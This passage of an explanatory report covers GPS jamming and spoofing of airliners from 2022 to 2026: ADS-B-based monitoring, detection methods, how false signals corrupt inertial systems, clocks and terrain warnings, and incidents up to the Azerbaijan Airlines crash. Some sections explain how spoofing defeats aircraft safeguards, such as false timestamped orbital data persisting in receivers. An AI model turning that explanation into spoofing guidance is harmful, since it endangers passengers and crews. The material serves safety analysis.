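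Smith and colleagues cite a real-world case in which emissions from a military radar accidentally caused a series of false terrain warnings near an airport. Public evidence does not show whether anyone has deliberately spoofed an aircraft's altimeter, and a brief attack could look like a fault or ordinary interference. An altimeter that varied its sweep unpredictably would be harder to spoof. The FAA's new tolerance limits cover the strength of outside signals but not whether an echo is genuine.

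## 2022 to 2026: measuring the spread of satellite navigation interference

Interference with satellite navigation was already routine, whereas the 5G dispute was mostly about interference that might happen. By August 2024, false signals were reaching about 1,500 flights a day. Official monitoring is patchy, so most figures come from researchers and volunteers who collect the ADS-B messages that aircraft broadcast.

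### Isolated cases up to 2022

Before 2023, interference seldom disrupted airliners. Kriezis and colleagues name incidents in Denver, Dallas and Nantes, France, as the most notable. Most interference was accidental. GPS World's *One GPS Mystery Solved, Another Remains* cites a two-year European Union study that found hundreds of thousands of potentially harmful signals and judged only about a tenth of them intentional. Many of the intentional signals come from small illegal jammers, which some truck drivers use to stop their employers from tracking them.

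Even a weak signal could be dangerous. In 2019, a passenger aircraft was approaching Sun Valley, Idaho, in smoke and haze when interference from a source that was never identified drew it off course towards a mountain. A radar controller hundreds of miles away noticed and intervened.

In January 2022 a transmitter near Denver International Airport began broadcasting on the GPS frequency by mistake. Pilots noticed first, according to CISA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022), and the interference lasted 33 hours before the FCC found the transmitter and had it shut down. It affected receivers up to about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) away on the ground, but up to 230 nautical miles (426 kilometres) away at 36,000 feet. The horizon explains the difference:

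d = √(2Rh)

Here d is the distance to the radio horizon from height h. R is about 8,500 kilometres, a third more than the Earth's radius, because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. At a height of 11 kilometres, d is about 432 kilometres, so the signal disrupted GPS almost as far away as the Earth's curvature allowed.

GPS interference around Dallas began on 17 October 2022, and officials closed a runway at Dallas-Fort Worth. Government representatives later said the disruption lasted 44 hours. According to London Economics (2024), Stanford University researchers found significant jamming for only about 24 hours, from 2:21 p.m. that day to 2:10 p.m. the next. An update to the RNT Foundation's *FAA Warns Airline Pilots as GPS Signals Disrupted Around Dallas* (2022) explains that the air traffic system took the other 20 hours to recover.

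The cause remains unknown. The FAA found "no evidence of intentional interference", but this does not show that the interference was accidental, because nobody can know the motive behind an unidentified transmitter. Ramos (2022) repeated a report that military operations had been ruled out. In November 2022 government representatives told a federal advisory board that the interference had stopped on its own and that they had never found the source. The Stanford researchers were still looking for it in February 2023, and no later public account appears to identify it.

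### The military cause

Interference grew quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, had been recording satellite navigation outages since 2014. Kriezis and colleagues cite evidence that the share of flights reporting interference rose rapidly from 2022 and that the affected area spread from northeastern Europe to the Mediterranean. Bulgaria's aviation authority also noticed more jamming and spoofing from February 2022, according to Meduza (2025).

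Armed forces use jamming and spoofing signals because a drone or missile that navigates by satellite may miss its target if it loses its position or computes a false one. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that these signals were reaching a growing number of airliners. An airliner at cruising altitude can receive them 400 kilometres from the fighting.

In August 2024 Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that Russian forces were using for spoofing. OPSGROUP reported that spoofing in the area then fell significantly, which is unusually direct evidence of a military source. The rig's operators had been targeting ships, but aircraft received the same signals. Police and security agencies also jam or spoof GPS to bring down drones at borders and large events.

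The locations of spoofing change with the conflicts. When spoofing of airliners became a serious problem in September 2023, about 80% of incidents were between Baghdad and the northern and Iranian edges of Iraq's airspace. By November it had spread to the airspace around Cairo, Tel Aviv and Beirut. In 2024 it appeared around the Black Sea, in western Russia and the Baltic states, near the Korean border and along the border between India and Pakistan. By August 2024 Iraq had relatively little spoofing, and the airspace around Cyprus had the most spoofed flights in the world.

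### How ADS-B reveals interference

ADS-B has no field that measures interference directly, according to *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares*. Analysts infer it from two quality values that aircraft broadcast alongside their position. The navigation accuracy category for position (NACp) gives the radius of a circle that has a 95% chance of containing the aircraft. Wingbits' *Live GPS Interference Monitoring* lists 11 as less than 3 metres and 0 as more than 10 nautical miles or unknown. The navigation integrity category (NIC) gives a wider radius, which the position error should almost never exceed without an alert.

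During jamming, both values fall, often to 0. Spoofing with self-consistent signals may leave them high, but it often makes the reported position jump impossibly far. If an aircraft reports a position near Cyprus and then, ten seconds later, one in Beirut, 200 kilometres away, it would have to be flying at 20 kilometres per second.

GPSJAM, a public map that the aviation analyst John Wiseman launched in February 2022, uses the accuracy values. It divides the world into hexagons and counts the aircraft that reported good or bad accuracy in each one over 24 hours. GPSJAM's *FAQ* gives the formula:

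percentage = 100 × (bad − 1) / (good + bad)

If 60 aircraft cross a hexagon in a day and 5 of them report bad accuracy, the result is 100 × (5 − 1) / 60, or 6.7%. The map shows hexagons in green below 2%, yellow from 2% to 10% and red above 10%, so this one is yellow. With 8 bad reports, the result would be 11.7% and the hexagon would be red.

Subtracting 1 prevents a single faulty aircraft from colouring a quiet area. If one of five aircraft has a fault, the result is 0% instead of 20%. But if jamming affects the only aircraft that crosses a hexagon all day, the result is also 0%.

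Counting over a whole day can hide short events too. About 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes over the southern North Sea while GPSJAM's daily map stayed green, according to HEXBIRD's unsigned analysis, *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026). If 500 aircraft cross a hexagon in a day and 9 of them lose GPS, the formula gives only 1.6%.

### Blind spots and false alarms

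The maps have no data where there are no volunteer receivers or no aircraft. Airliners avoid active war zones, so the maps can be blank where jamming is probably strongest. The maps also show conditions at the height of the aircraft. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, warns operators of critical infrastructure against using them to judge interference on the ground. At Denver, the affected area was more than four times wider at cruising height than at ground level.

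Low values don't always mean jamming. Old avionics may always report poor accuracy, a receiver can fail on a single aircraft, and disturbances in the upper atmosphere can lower the values. From its first weeks, GPSJAM showed apparent interference over parts of Texas and Oklahoma, but only on working days. Zixi Liu, a doctoral student at Stanford, traced the pattern to military training aircraft. During aerobatics they turned their antennas away from the satellites and briefly lost the signals, while other aircraft nearby reported no trouble.

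AEROJAMMING, a Czech monitoring system, reduces such errors by comparing the accuracy an aircraft reports with the accuracy it should have been able to achieve. The system detects jamming but not spoofing.

Aircraft that broadcast an inertial position cause the opposite error. Inertial drift is slow, so an aircraft could keep reporting good accuracy for some time after losing its satellite signals, and a map would count it as unaffected. CANSO says ADS-B takes its position only from GNSS, but GPSJAM and Wingbits warn that the reported accuracy can come from an inertial system.

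### Checking each position against the flight path

Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, developed a way to find false positions without relying on the quality values. They tested it on 607 million reports that OpenSky, a network of volunteer receivers, collected from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026.

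Their program first selects reports that imply a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice that of an airliner. Inaccurate receiver clocks cause many of these high readings. If an aircraft flies 500 metres in two seconds but a receiver records the interval as half a second, the apparent speed is 1,000 metres per second, although both positions are correct.

To remove these cases, the program fits a smooth curve to up to 100 neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect one. It then measures how far the suspect position is from the curve and from the previous report, and counts it as an anomaly only if both distances are unusually large for that part of the flight. It then looks for clusters of anomalies in place, height and time that involve at least two aircraft, because an equipment fault normally affects one aircraft while interference can affect several.

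South Korea had warned pilots about unreliable GPS in the airspace around Incheon from 29 December to 31 January. The program found no clusters in the four weeks before the warning, 250 during it and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier method based on position jumps found 56, 47 and 30 over the same periods, so it did not distinguish the warning period from the others. On 5 January, 6 of 14 aircraft crossing an area south of Seoul had false positions.

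The program confirmed 3,065 anomalies during the warning period. More than 99% of them had high NIC values, and more than 99% had high NACp values, so a map based on those values would have missed nearly all of them. That figure can't be applied to all interference, because the program detects only jumps in position, and jamming that stops an aircraft from reporting any position produces no jump. The warning is only a rough check on the results because it did not record when each episode of interference happened. Park and colleagues suggest confirming the timing with independent measurements.

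### Receivers on the ground

Receivers at airports could provide those measurements. Kriezis and colleagues tested a receiver costing less than $400 at Norway's Jammertest in September 2024. It measures the total radio power in the GPS band and how clearly each satellite's signal stands out from the noise. Jamming increases the power and makes the signals less clear by a matching amount. Spoofing also increases the power, but the signals stay clearer than they would if the added power were only noise.

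The system gave an alert when the power rose by about 56%, a threshold chosen to produce roughly one false alarm every 12 days. It was right more than 99% of the time about whether there was interference, but it recognised spoofing only 53% to 67% of the time when it used a geostationary satellite, whose signal has a steady strength, and almost never when it used GPS satellites. In two of the seven spoofing tests, the receiver did not lock on to the false signals, so the method had nothing to classify. The tests used only meaconing, so the results may not apply to other kinds of spoofing.

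An airport could afford dozens of these receivers. Madrid's nine-station system can also locate a transmitter, but equipment of that class costs millions of euros. Both kinds cover only the area around them, so ADS-B remains the main source for worldwide counts.

### How many flights?

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) contains the most widely quoted counts of spoofed flights, which come from an analysis of ADS-B data by Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services. Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. Between 15 July and 15 August it affected 41,000 flights, or about 1,300 a day. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day worldwide, so this was a little over 1% of traffic, concentrated in a few regions.

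The analysts could determine where the spoofing began for only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights, because jamming had often already removed the aircraft's true position, so the ranking of regions is based on about 41% of the cases. The total of 41,000 may also be too low, since ADS-B does not reveal all spoofing.

The growth rate is less certain than the August figure. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (July 2024) gave averages of 200 flights a day for the first quarter and 900 for the second. Two months later, the workgroup's report gave 300 a day for the first two quarters. It described the rise from 300 to 1,500 as a 500% increase, but the correct figure is 400%.

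CANSO, citing the same OPSGROUP report, gives a higher figure of more than 3,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing a day in August 2024. The report's key findings give 1,500 spoofed flights a day. The figures may differ because CANSO includes jamming and one flight can have several incidents. But CANSO's starting figure of 300 a day in January matches OPSGROUP's count of spoofed flights alone. The tenfold rise CANSO reports therefore probably compares spoofed flights with incidents of both kinds, and 1,500 is the safer figure for spoofing.

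Counts that depend on reports are much lower. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. That is about 57 a day, and the 21-month total is smaller than the number of spoofed flights found in ADS-B data in a single month. In one region beside a conflict zone, controllers filed 2,653 reports in 2024, about 30% of them for spoofing. CANSO expects the true number there to be higher, because reporting rules are unclear and crews do not report every case.

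The airline association IATA reported that satellite navigation interference rose 175% from 2023 to 2024 and spoofing rose 500%, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2025). Widespread spoofing of airliners began only in September 2023, so the 500% increase is from a low base.

Barodzka cites industry tracking data for 2025 of more than 1,500 affected flights a day, and more than 122,000 in the first four months. The second figure averages about 1,000 a day, so the two may cover different areas or periods. Both include jamming, so they can't show whether spoofing has increased since August 2024. No comparable worldwide count for 2026 appears to be public.

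### The regions now worst affected

The locations of interference are clearer than the totals. GPSJAM most often shows interference around the Black Sea and the Baltic, across the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East, and over the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. It also frequently shows interference near Lahore in Pakistan and Yangon in Myanmar. CANSO's 2026 list is similar but adds the Arctic.

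Recent events suggest that interference is reaching farther into northern Europe. HEXBIRD's North Sea analysis puts the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. HEXBIRD's *GPS jamming reached Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026 (visual brief)* (2026) describes jamming over Stockholm and the northern Baltic. Both analyses are unsigned, so they are weaker evidence than the long-running maps.

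### What the data can settle: the flight to Plovdiv

On 31 August 2025, a Dassault Falcon 900 carrying European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen flew from Warsaw to Plovdiv, Bulgaria. Near the airport, the pilots reported a problem with GPS and asked to land using the instrument landing system. The next day, the Financial Times reported that suspected Russian interference had forced the aircraft to circle for an hour and land with paper maps. The Commission said that Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. Bulgaria's transport minister later denied giving the Commission any such information (Nilsson-Julien and Jones, 2025, *Conflicting reports emerge on suspected Russian GPS jamming*).

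Flight data settles part of the dispute. The flight took only nine minutes longer than scheduled, so the aircraft did not circle for an hour. Flightradar24's *Ursula von der Leyen’s flight to Plovdiv* shows that the aircraft broadcast a NIC of 8 and a NACp of 10, both signs of good reception, all the way from Warsaw. GPSJAM also showed no interference over Plovdiv that day.

The same aircraft had encountered jamming the day before over southwestern Estonia, where its NIC fell from 8 to 0 and its NACp from 11 to 0 for about 11 minutes. Because its equipment could reveal jamming, the steady values near Plovdiv are strong evidence that nobody was jamming the receiver that supplied its ADS-B position.

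Spoofing is harder to exclude. Mahmoud Elsanhoury, of the University of Vaasa in Finland, told Euronews that a spoofer can make reception look good, and that good reception on an aircraft flying in circles would point strongly to spoofing. But the aircraft had not circled for an hour, and Flightradar24 found no clearly anomalous positions. Flightradar24 could have missed a small, smooth shift in the reported position, but such a shift would not easily explain why the crew noticed a problem. Multilateration could test for one because it does not depend on the reported position.

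The data does not show what went wrong in the cockpit. Flightradar24's Ian Petchenik suggested that the interference could have come from inside the aircraft or from another source. A fault in equipment that did not supply the ADS-B position would also fit the data. Bulgaria's prime minister told parliament there was no evidence of prolonged jamming, but later said that onboard devices might still have been affected and ordered an investigation. The aircraft's computers could show what failed, but even if they recorded jamming, neither their records nor ADS-B would identify the transmitter's operator.

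## 2023 to 2026: what spoofing does inside an airliner

ADS-B data can reveal a false position, but pilots' reports gave the first evidence of how the error spreads through an aircraft's systems. In September 2023, crews over northern Iraq lost their navigation systems and had to ask controllers for headings. OPSGROUP founder Mark Zee published the first 12 reports in the group's *Flights misled over position, navigation failure follows* (2023), and had 20 within days.

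Most of the reports came from airway UM688, which runs south through Iraq close to the Iranian border. Typically, the GPS position jumped by 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres), and then the inertial systems, the ground beacon inputs and the clock failed. One Boeing 777 crew had to ask controllers, in effect, what time it was and where the aircraft was.

In one case, the display showed the aircraft over Baghdad when it was 60 nautical miles farther east. An autopilot correcting for that error would turn east, towards Iran. *GPS Spoofing Update* (Zee, 2023) quotes the crew of an Embraer Legacy 650, who noticed a problem only when the autopilot began turning left and right. They were about 80 nautical miles off track and nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

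### Why the inertial systems failed

The industry had prepared for jamming. Aviation Week's *Be Ready If You Lose GNSS Signal, Airbus Advises Pilots* reported earlier advice from Airbus that spoofing had "not created any problem yet". If an aircraft lost its satellite signals, the flight management system (FMS) would fall back on the inertial reference system (IRS) and ground beacons. In the same advice, according to GPS World, Airbus told pilots that losing the signals would not shift the map. That is true of jamming, but a spoofed receiver still reports a working signal, so the FMS does not switch to the fallback.

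Zee wrote that the first reports sounded "unthinkable", because an inertial reference system (IRS) should work independently. An operator of Boeing 767s made the same argument to an inertial systems expert, who replied that false GPS data could corrupt the IRS's position but not its alignment.

The weakness is in the hybrid IRS, which uses GPS to correct its drift. In a simplified version, each correction moves the inertial position part of the way towards the GPS position:

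new position = inertial position + K × (GPS position − inertial position)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when GPS appears more accurate. If K is 0.1 and the false position is 60 nautical miles away, the first correction adds 6 nautical miles of error, and after seven corrections the error is about 31 nautical miles. Real systems use more complex calculations and could reject a sudden jump, but Zee reported that most aircraft had no software to recognise one. Crews who disconnected GPS within about a minute could sometimes prevent wider failures, which is consistent with an error that builds up over repeated corrections.

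Carrying several navigation units does not help if they all use the same false position. Near Cairo on 16 October 2023, a Bombardier Global 7500 received false GPS signals three times. The second encounter disabled one GPS receiver and all three inertial systems, and the third disabled both receivers and all three inertial systems.

A hybrid IRS also calculates a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not change. But OPSGROUP found that the FMS usually selects the hybrid position, because it is normally more accurate. An older, self-contained IRS is at risk only if the crew initializes it on the ground with a false GPS position.

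### From the receiver to the map

Older flight management systems prioritize GPS, then ground beacons, then inertial data. Newer ones select the source that reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed GPS receiver can report very high accuracy.

A false position can also make the FMS discard good beacons. The system stores each beacon's location and uses it to check whether the beacon is in range. Suppose a DME station is 30 nautical miles east of the aircraft and the false position is 60 nautical miles west of the true one. The FMS then calculates that the station is 90 nautical miles away, which conflicts with the measured distance of 30, and may reject the station as too distant. Automatic tuning can also fail, because the FMS chooses beacons near its computed position.

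With no usable source left, the FMS resorts to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known point and the aircraft's speed, direction and time in flight. That happened to a Bombardier Challenger 604 north of Baghdad. Its instruments showed a ground speed of zero and a wind of 250 knots. An aircraft calculates wind from two other velocities:

wind = velocity over the ground − velocity through the air

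If a false position stays fixed, the aircraft's movement through the air looks like a strong headwind. The crew needed headings from controllers all the way to Doha.

Smaller errors can be harder to notice. The navigation display may show the aircraft slightly to one side of its real location, and OPSGROUP received several reports of crews who almost landed on the wrong parallel runway. In October 2023 a Bombardier Global Express leaving Tel Aviv received a GPS position over Beirut. Its crew learned from a controller that they were heading for a forbidden area.

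### The clock, the data link and ADS-B

Spoofing has also shifted aircraft clocks by up to 12 hours and sometimes changes the date. EASA's *SIB 2022-02R2* (2023), a safety bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, lists fuel calculations among the functions that can give misleading results when the time is wrong. One respondent to an OPSGROUP survey reported that an onboard file server failed because its security certificates appeared to have expired, but OPSGROUP did not verify this.

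The wrong time can also cut the data link, which carries text messages between pilots and controllers. One of the two main systems compares the aircraft's time with the ground's, rejects messages that seem too old or are dated in the future, and may end the connection. The other doesn't make this comparison, so it keeps working, but it may label new messages as delayed. Crews who lose the link must use voice radio, which takes up more of a controller's time.

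ADS-B broadcasts the false position to everyone else. Controllers with radar may notice the mismatch, but other aircraft can show the spoofed aircraft in the wrong place. Sources differ on whether this affects TCAS. OPSGROUP says that TCAS works normally within about 40 nautical miles, where it can check other aircraft itself. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns in its bulletin *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* that spoofing may feed TCAS false data. TCAS measures range by timing replies, so its core function should still work, but some displays mix its targets with ADS-B traffic.

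In several cases in 2024, emergency beacons sent false locations because their own GPS receivers were wrong. Rescue services found the true locations because satellites can also calculate a beacon's position from the timing and frequency of its signal.

### False and missing terrain warnings

GPS spoofing does not affect the basic part of a terrain warning system, which uses the radio altimeter. The look-ahead part, which uses the stored terrain map, can take its horizontal position from the IRS, but it relies on GPS for altitude:

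computed clearance = GPS altitude − terrain height

A British long-haul pilot described one such case in an article carried by Magzter. The aircraft was cruising at 11,500 metres when its instruments showed 500 metres and the terrain alarm sounded. If the ground below were 1,500 metres high, the formula would place the aircraft 1,000 metres beneath the surface.

If the GPS altitude is instead 1,000 metres too high, an aircraft 300 metres above a ridge has a computed clearance of 1,300 metres, and the look-ahead function gives no warning. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association said missing warnings are as dangerous as false ones.

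Disconnecting GPS from the FMS does not protect the terrain system, which has its own GPS input. The cargo airline UPS warned its pilots of this in December 2023, according to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024). Crews can switch off the terrain system's look-ahead function, but the basic warnings that remain give less time to react. Spoofing may also affect the weather radar, because some models take GPS data from the terrain system. Crews have reported that large storms directly ahead did not appear on the display.

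Obeying a false terrain warning can be dangerous. Pilots are trained to climb immediately, but a cruising airliner has little spare speed or thrust, and some crews reported that their speed fell rapidly towards a stall. A sudden climb can also take the aircraft through another aircraft's altitude. TCAS gives less help in avoiding a collision during the climb because it suppresses its resolution advisories while a terrain warning is active.

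The Iraqi Civil Aviation Authority's *GNSS Jamming/ Spoofing in Baghdad FIR ORBB* (2023) counted 205 interference reports from August to December 2023, 34 of which included terrain warnings. Most of the 34 came from Turkish Airlines crews who abandoned their landings because of the warnings. The airline explained that Airbus procedures require crews to climb unless it is daylight, they can see the airport and there is clearly no obstacle. A crew that tries the same approach again at night may get the same false warning.

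### Why some aircraft resist better

OPSGROUP found that every aircraft type with GPS was vulnerable, but the same signal can have very different effects on different aircraft. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes the differences to the receiver's model and software, its antenna, and how the manufacturer connected the receiver to other systems. Aireon's *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) adds that the most robust aircraft may cross an affected area without symptoms.

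One of the main differences between airliners is how they combine inertial and satellite data. Airbus' *GNSS Interference* shows two arrangements. In the hybrid one, the inertial system sends the FMS a position that already includes GPS. In the other, the inertial position stays separate, so the FMS can compare it with GPS. A photograph in OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) shows an Airbus A320 over Iraq whose FMS kept the correct position while its GPS receiver gave a false position and altitude. A correct FMS position protects the route, but not necessarily the clock, ADS-B or the terrain warning system, which take GPS data separately.

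Boeing is collecting evidence from aircraft in service. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which symptoms an aircraft had and where. Boeing also aims to update the software so that spoofing causes only a loss of GPS (*Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference*, 2025). Losing GPS would still be a nuisance, but it would start the fallback that airliners already have.

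### Faults that outlast the false signal

The Challenger's GPS did not recover until the crew started the aircraft for its flight home two days later. A likely reason for such lasting faults is that the receiver stores false data about the satellites' orbits.

Orbital data carries a timestamp, and a receiver needs up to 30 seconds to download each satellite's set. A receiver may use a simple rule to keep the data current:

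replace the stored data only if the new timestamp is later

Suppose a spoofer broadcasts a time of 18:00 when the true time is 14:00, along with false orbits for satellites 13 to 20. The real satellites above the horizon are numbers 1 to 10. When the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, its receiver picks up those ten again, and the position and time look correct. Over the next few hours, some of them set and satellites 14 to 20 rise. The receiver already holds false data for these satellites with a later timestamp than their real data, so it ignores the real data and calculates its position from the false orbits.

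RAIM can exclude one bad satellite but not most of them, so the position gets worse as the good satellites disappear. A warm restart doesn't clear the error because it keeps the stored orbits. Only a full reset, or a fresh download after the false timestamp has expired, clears it. Some receivers have had to go back to the manufacturer.

OPSGROUP presents this sequence as a plausible worst case, and not every receiver follows the same rule. Its best example is United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which was spoofed early in the flight. Its recorded track jumped about for the rest of the journey, which fits neither a working receiver nor the smooth drift of an inertial system. A mixture of true and false orbits in the receiver's memory would explain the jumps, but the track alone can't prove that this was the cause.

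IATA's data from about 370,000 flights shows that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases, long enough for an airliner to cover about 450 kilometres. The terrain warning system can also store false data after the receiver has recovered, which explains why some false alerts come only at the destination. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025) warns that effects may appear on a later flight.

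Controllers far from any conflict therefore have to handle the resulting failures. In one oceanic control area, the share of traffic with GPS failures rose from 1% in January 2024 to 3% in June. Over the North Atlantic, aircraft without accurate navigation or a data link need more space around them, so controllers often send them to lower altitudes, where they burn more fuel. ICAO reported the same problem in early 2025, according to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*.

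### What the 2024 working group found

In 2024, an OPSGROUP working group of 950 participants, including pilots, controllers, manufacturers and regulators, spent six weeks studying spoofing. They identified eight general safety concerns and 33 specific ones. They ranked the damage to terrain warning systems highest, because those systems had taken decades to make crashes into terrain rare. They were almost as worried about receivers that appear to have recovered but still hold false data, especially if a crew then uses GPS to approach an airport in cloud.

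One air traffic control centre told the group that its controllers filed 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing from January to July 2024. In 382 of those cases, about 19%, the aircraft needed headings from controllers because it could not navigate by itself. The centre attributed 36 terrain warnings, 14 TCAS problems and 8 uncoordinated climbs to spoofing. These figures are stronger evidence than opinions, but they come from one unnamed centre in an affected region and include only the cases that controllers reported.

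OPSGROUP also surveyed flight crew and received 1,997 replies. About 70% of respondents rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91% as moderate or higher. Respondents chose whether to take part, and 74% had experienced spoofing, so the survey can't show how worried pilots are in general. It is more useful as a record of what exposed crews have seen. OPSGROUP asked respondents whether spoofing had put them in unsafe situations but did not publish the answers.

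### Serious incidents in 2025 and 2026

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 from London was approaching Bacău in Romania when GPS failure warnings appeared several times. The navigation system still indicated high accuracy, but the aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) to the right of the landing beam. As the crew tried to rejoin it, the terrain warning sounded. They climbed to about 11,000 feet (3,350 metres), asked controllers for headings and landed safely. *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, based on Romanian information, lists "proximity to ground" as well as the alarm, so the warning may have been genuine.

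Ten minutes before the alarm, controllers had told the crew that radar placed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles from its displayed position, according to Desteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*. The airline's inquiry blamed spoofing and found that the crew had trusted GPS too much, partly because the aircraft seemed to behave normally. It also cited fatigue and the extra workload of a captain's check flight. An airline has an interest in blaming an outside cause, so the official Romanian investigation will be better evidence of what corrupted the position.

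In August 2026, the crew of a French Bee Airbus A350 encountered jamming over the Red Sea and later found errors in their DME distances while descending to La Réunion, thousands of kilometres away. They landed safely using visual references. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* lists the investigation as half complete. The DME errors could be a lasting effect of the interference or a separate fault.

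### When crews learn to ignore a warning

Terrain warnings save lives because pilots respond to them immediately, and frequent false alarms weaken that reflex. If 99 warnings in 100 are false, a crew that ignores them all will be right 99 times, and each time will reinforce the habit. One pilot told OPSGROUP, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting".

The British pilot who heard the alarm at 11,500 metres was right to take no action, because no mountain on Earth is higher than 8,849 metres. The same reaction near Bacău could have been fatal. A crew descending at night towards hills cannot use altitude to tell that an alarm is false, and a false position may have misled them about which hills are below. About a quarter of the spoofing events that EASA recorded in 2024 happened on approach, according to an executive at Honeywell, which sells protective equipment.

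Crews may also stop responding to the basic warnings, which spoofing cannot corrupt. Both parts of the system can issue a "pull up" warning, and a crew close to the ground may not have time to work out which part issued it.

None of the spoofing cases described here ended in a crash, and the two fatal crashes associated with interference since 2024 involved jamming. OPSGROUP says crews can recover fully from most spoofing encounters during the flight. An expert quoted by Aerospace Innovations thought spoofing alone was unlikely to cause an aircraft to fly into terrain, because people still supervise the navigation.

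The record supports that reply for a single failure in otherwise good conditions. But the aircraft over Iraq and near Bacău depended on controllers who could see them on radar, which does not cover the middle of an ocean. An engine failure or a fire during the same flight would leave the crew to handle an emergency with unreliable instruments. In 2024, very few airlines had simulator training for spoofing, whose effects were hard to reproduce there.

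## 2024 to 2026: two fatal crashes in which satellite navigation was jammed

Since 2024, two aircraft have been in fatal crashes after their crews lost GPS in areas of military jamming. Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024 after a warhead damaged it over Russia, and 38 people died. An air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing all four people on board. Investigators do not appear to have published a final report on either crash, and people disagree about how much jamming contributed to each. One way to test their claims is to ask whether the crash would have happened without jamming.

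### Flight 8243 at Grozny

The Embraer 190 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, with 67 people on board. Kazakhstan led the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. The preliminary report from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия* (February 2025), reconstructs the flight from its recorders and radio calls.

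At 04:26 UTC (07:26 in Grozny), the crew told controllers that they had lost both GPS receivers. The report does not identify a jammer. However, a notice to pilots had warned since late November that satellite navigation might fail around the airport, and Russian forces were reportedly jamming GPS in the region to stop Ukrainian drones.

The instrument landing system (ILS) for runway 26 had been out of service since July, and the other precise approaches needed satellite signals. That left an approach using a non-directional beacon, an old ground aid that shows pilots its direction but gives no height guidance. The crew asked the tower for headings to fly this approach.

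At 04:37, as the aircraft reached about 13,000 feet (4,000 metres), the terrain warning sounded. Seconds later the flight recorder's clock jumped ahead by 4 minutes and 32 seconds. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* describes a gap in the aircraft's ADS-B positions from 04:25 to 04:37, then probably false positions until 04:40. Spoofing can cause terrain warnings, clock jumps and false positions, so the aircraft may have been spoofed as well as jammed. The investigators have not explained the clock error, which lasted until about 06:08, when the aircraft was over the Caspian Sea.

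The crew abandoned the first approach at 04:53 because it was unstable. They asked for another approach without satellite navigation, and the tower twice misunderstood this as a request for a satellite approach. At 05:02 the tower could not see the aircraft on its display, and the crew warned that their distance estimate might be wrong. By 05:07 the tower was giving them their position again. The cloud base was around 240 metres and visibility was about 3.4 kilometres.

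During the second approach, the tower put the aircraft's height at 330 metres, while the crew put it at 500. The difference is close to the airport's elevation of 164 metres, so the crew may have been reading height above sea level and the tower height above the airport. At 05:11 the crew gave up and said they were returning to Baku. When the tower asked if they could fly directly to a waypoint, they again said they had no GPS and needed a heading.

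At 05:13:31, as the aircraft climbed through 3,500 feet (1,070 metres), the cockpit recorder picked up a bang. Within 23 seconds all three hydraulic systems had lost pressure, and the rudder, elevators and ailerons stopped responding. A second bang followed two seconds later. The crew thought they had hit birds. They considered three other airports before choosing Aktau, across the Caspian, and steered by changing engine power. The aircraft crashed about 5 kilometres from the runway, 74 minutes after the first bang. Twenty-nine people survived.

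Investigators found holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, and removed many metal fragments. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport's *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025), an interim statement issued on the first anniversary of the crash, concluded that a warhead presumably caused the damage but could not establish whose it was. President Vladimir Putin had already acknowledged in October 2025 that the missile was Russian. Petrova's *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries attributed the crash to an unintentional air defence strike and announced a settlement.

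By March 2026, Kazakhstan had received all the expert findings and the commission was agreeing on its conclusions, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*.

### Did jamming kill the 38?

Campaigners for backups to GPS blame jamming for the deaths. RNTF's *38 Killed by GPS Jamming* (2026) argues that jamming disabled the airliner's ADS-B, so Russian forces could not identify the plane as friendly and fired at it.

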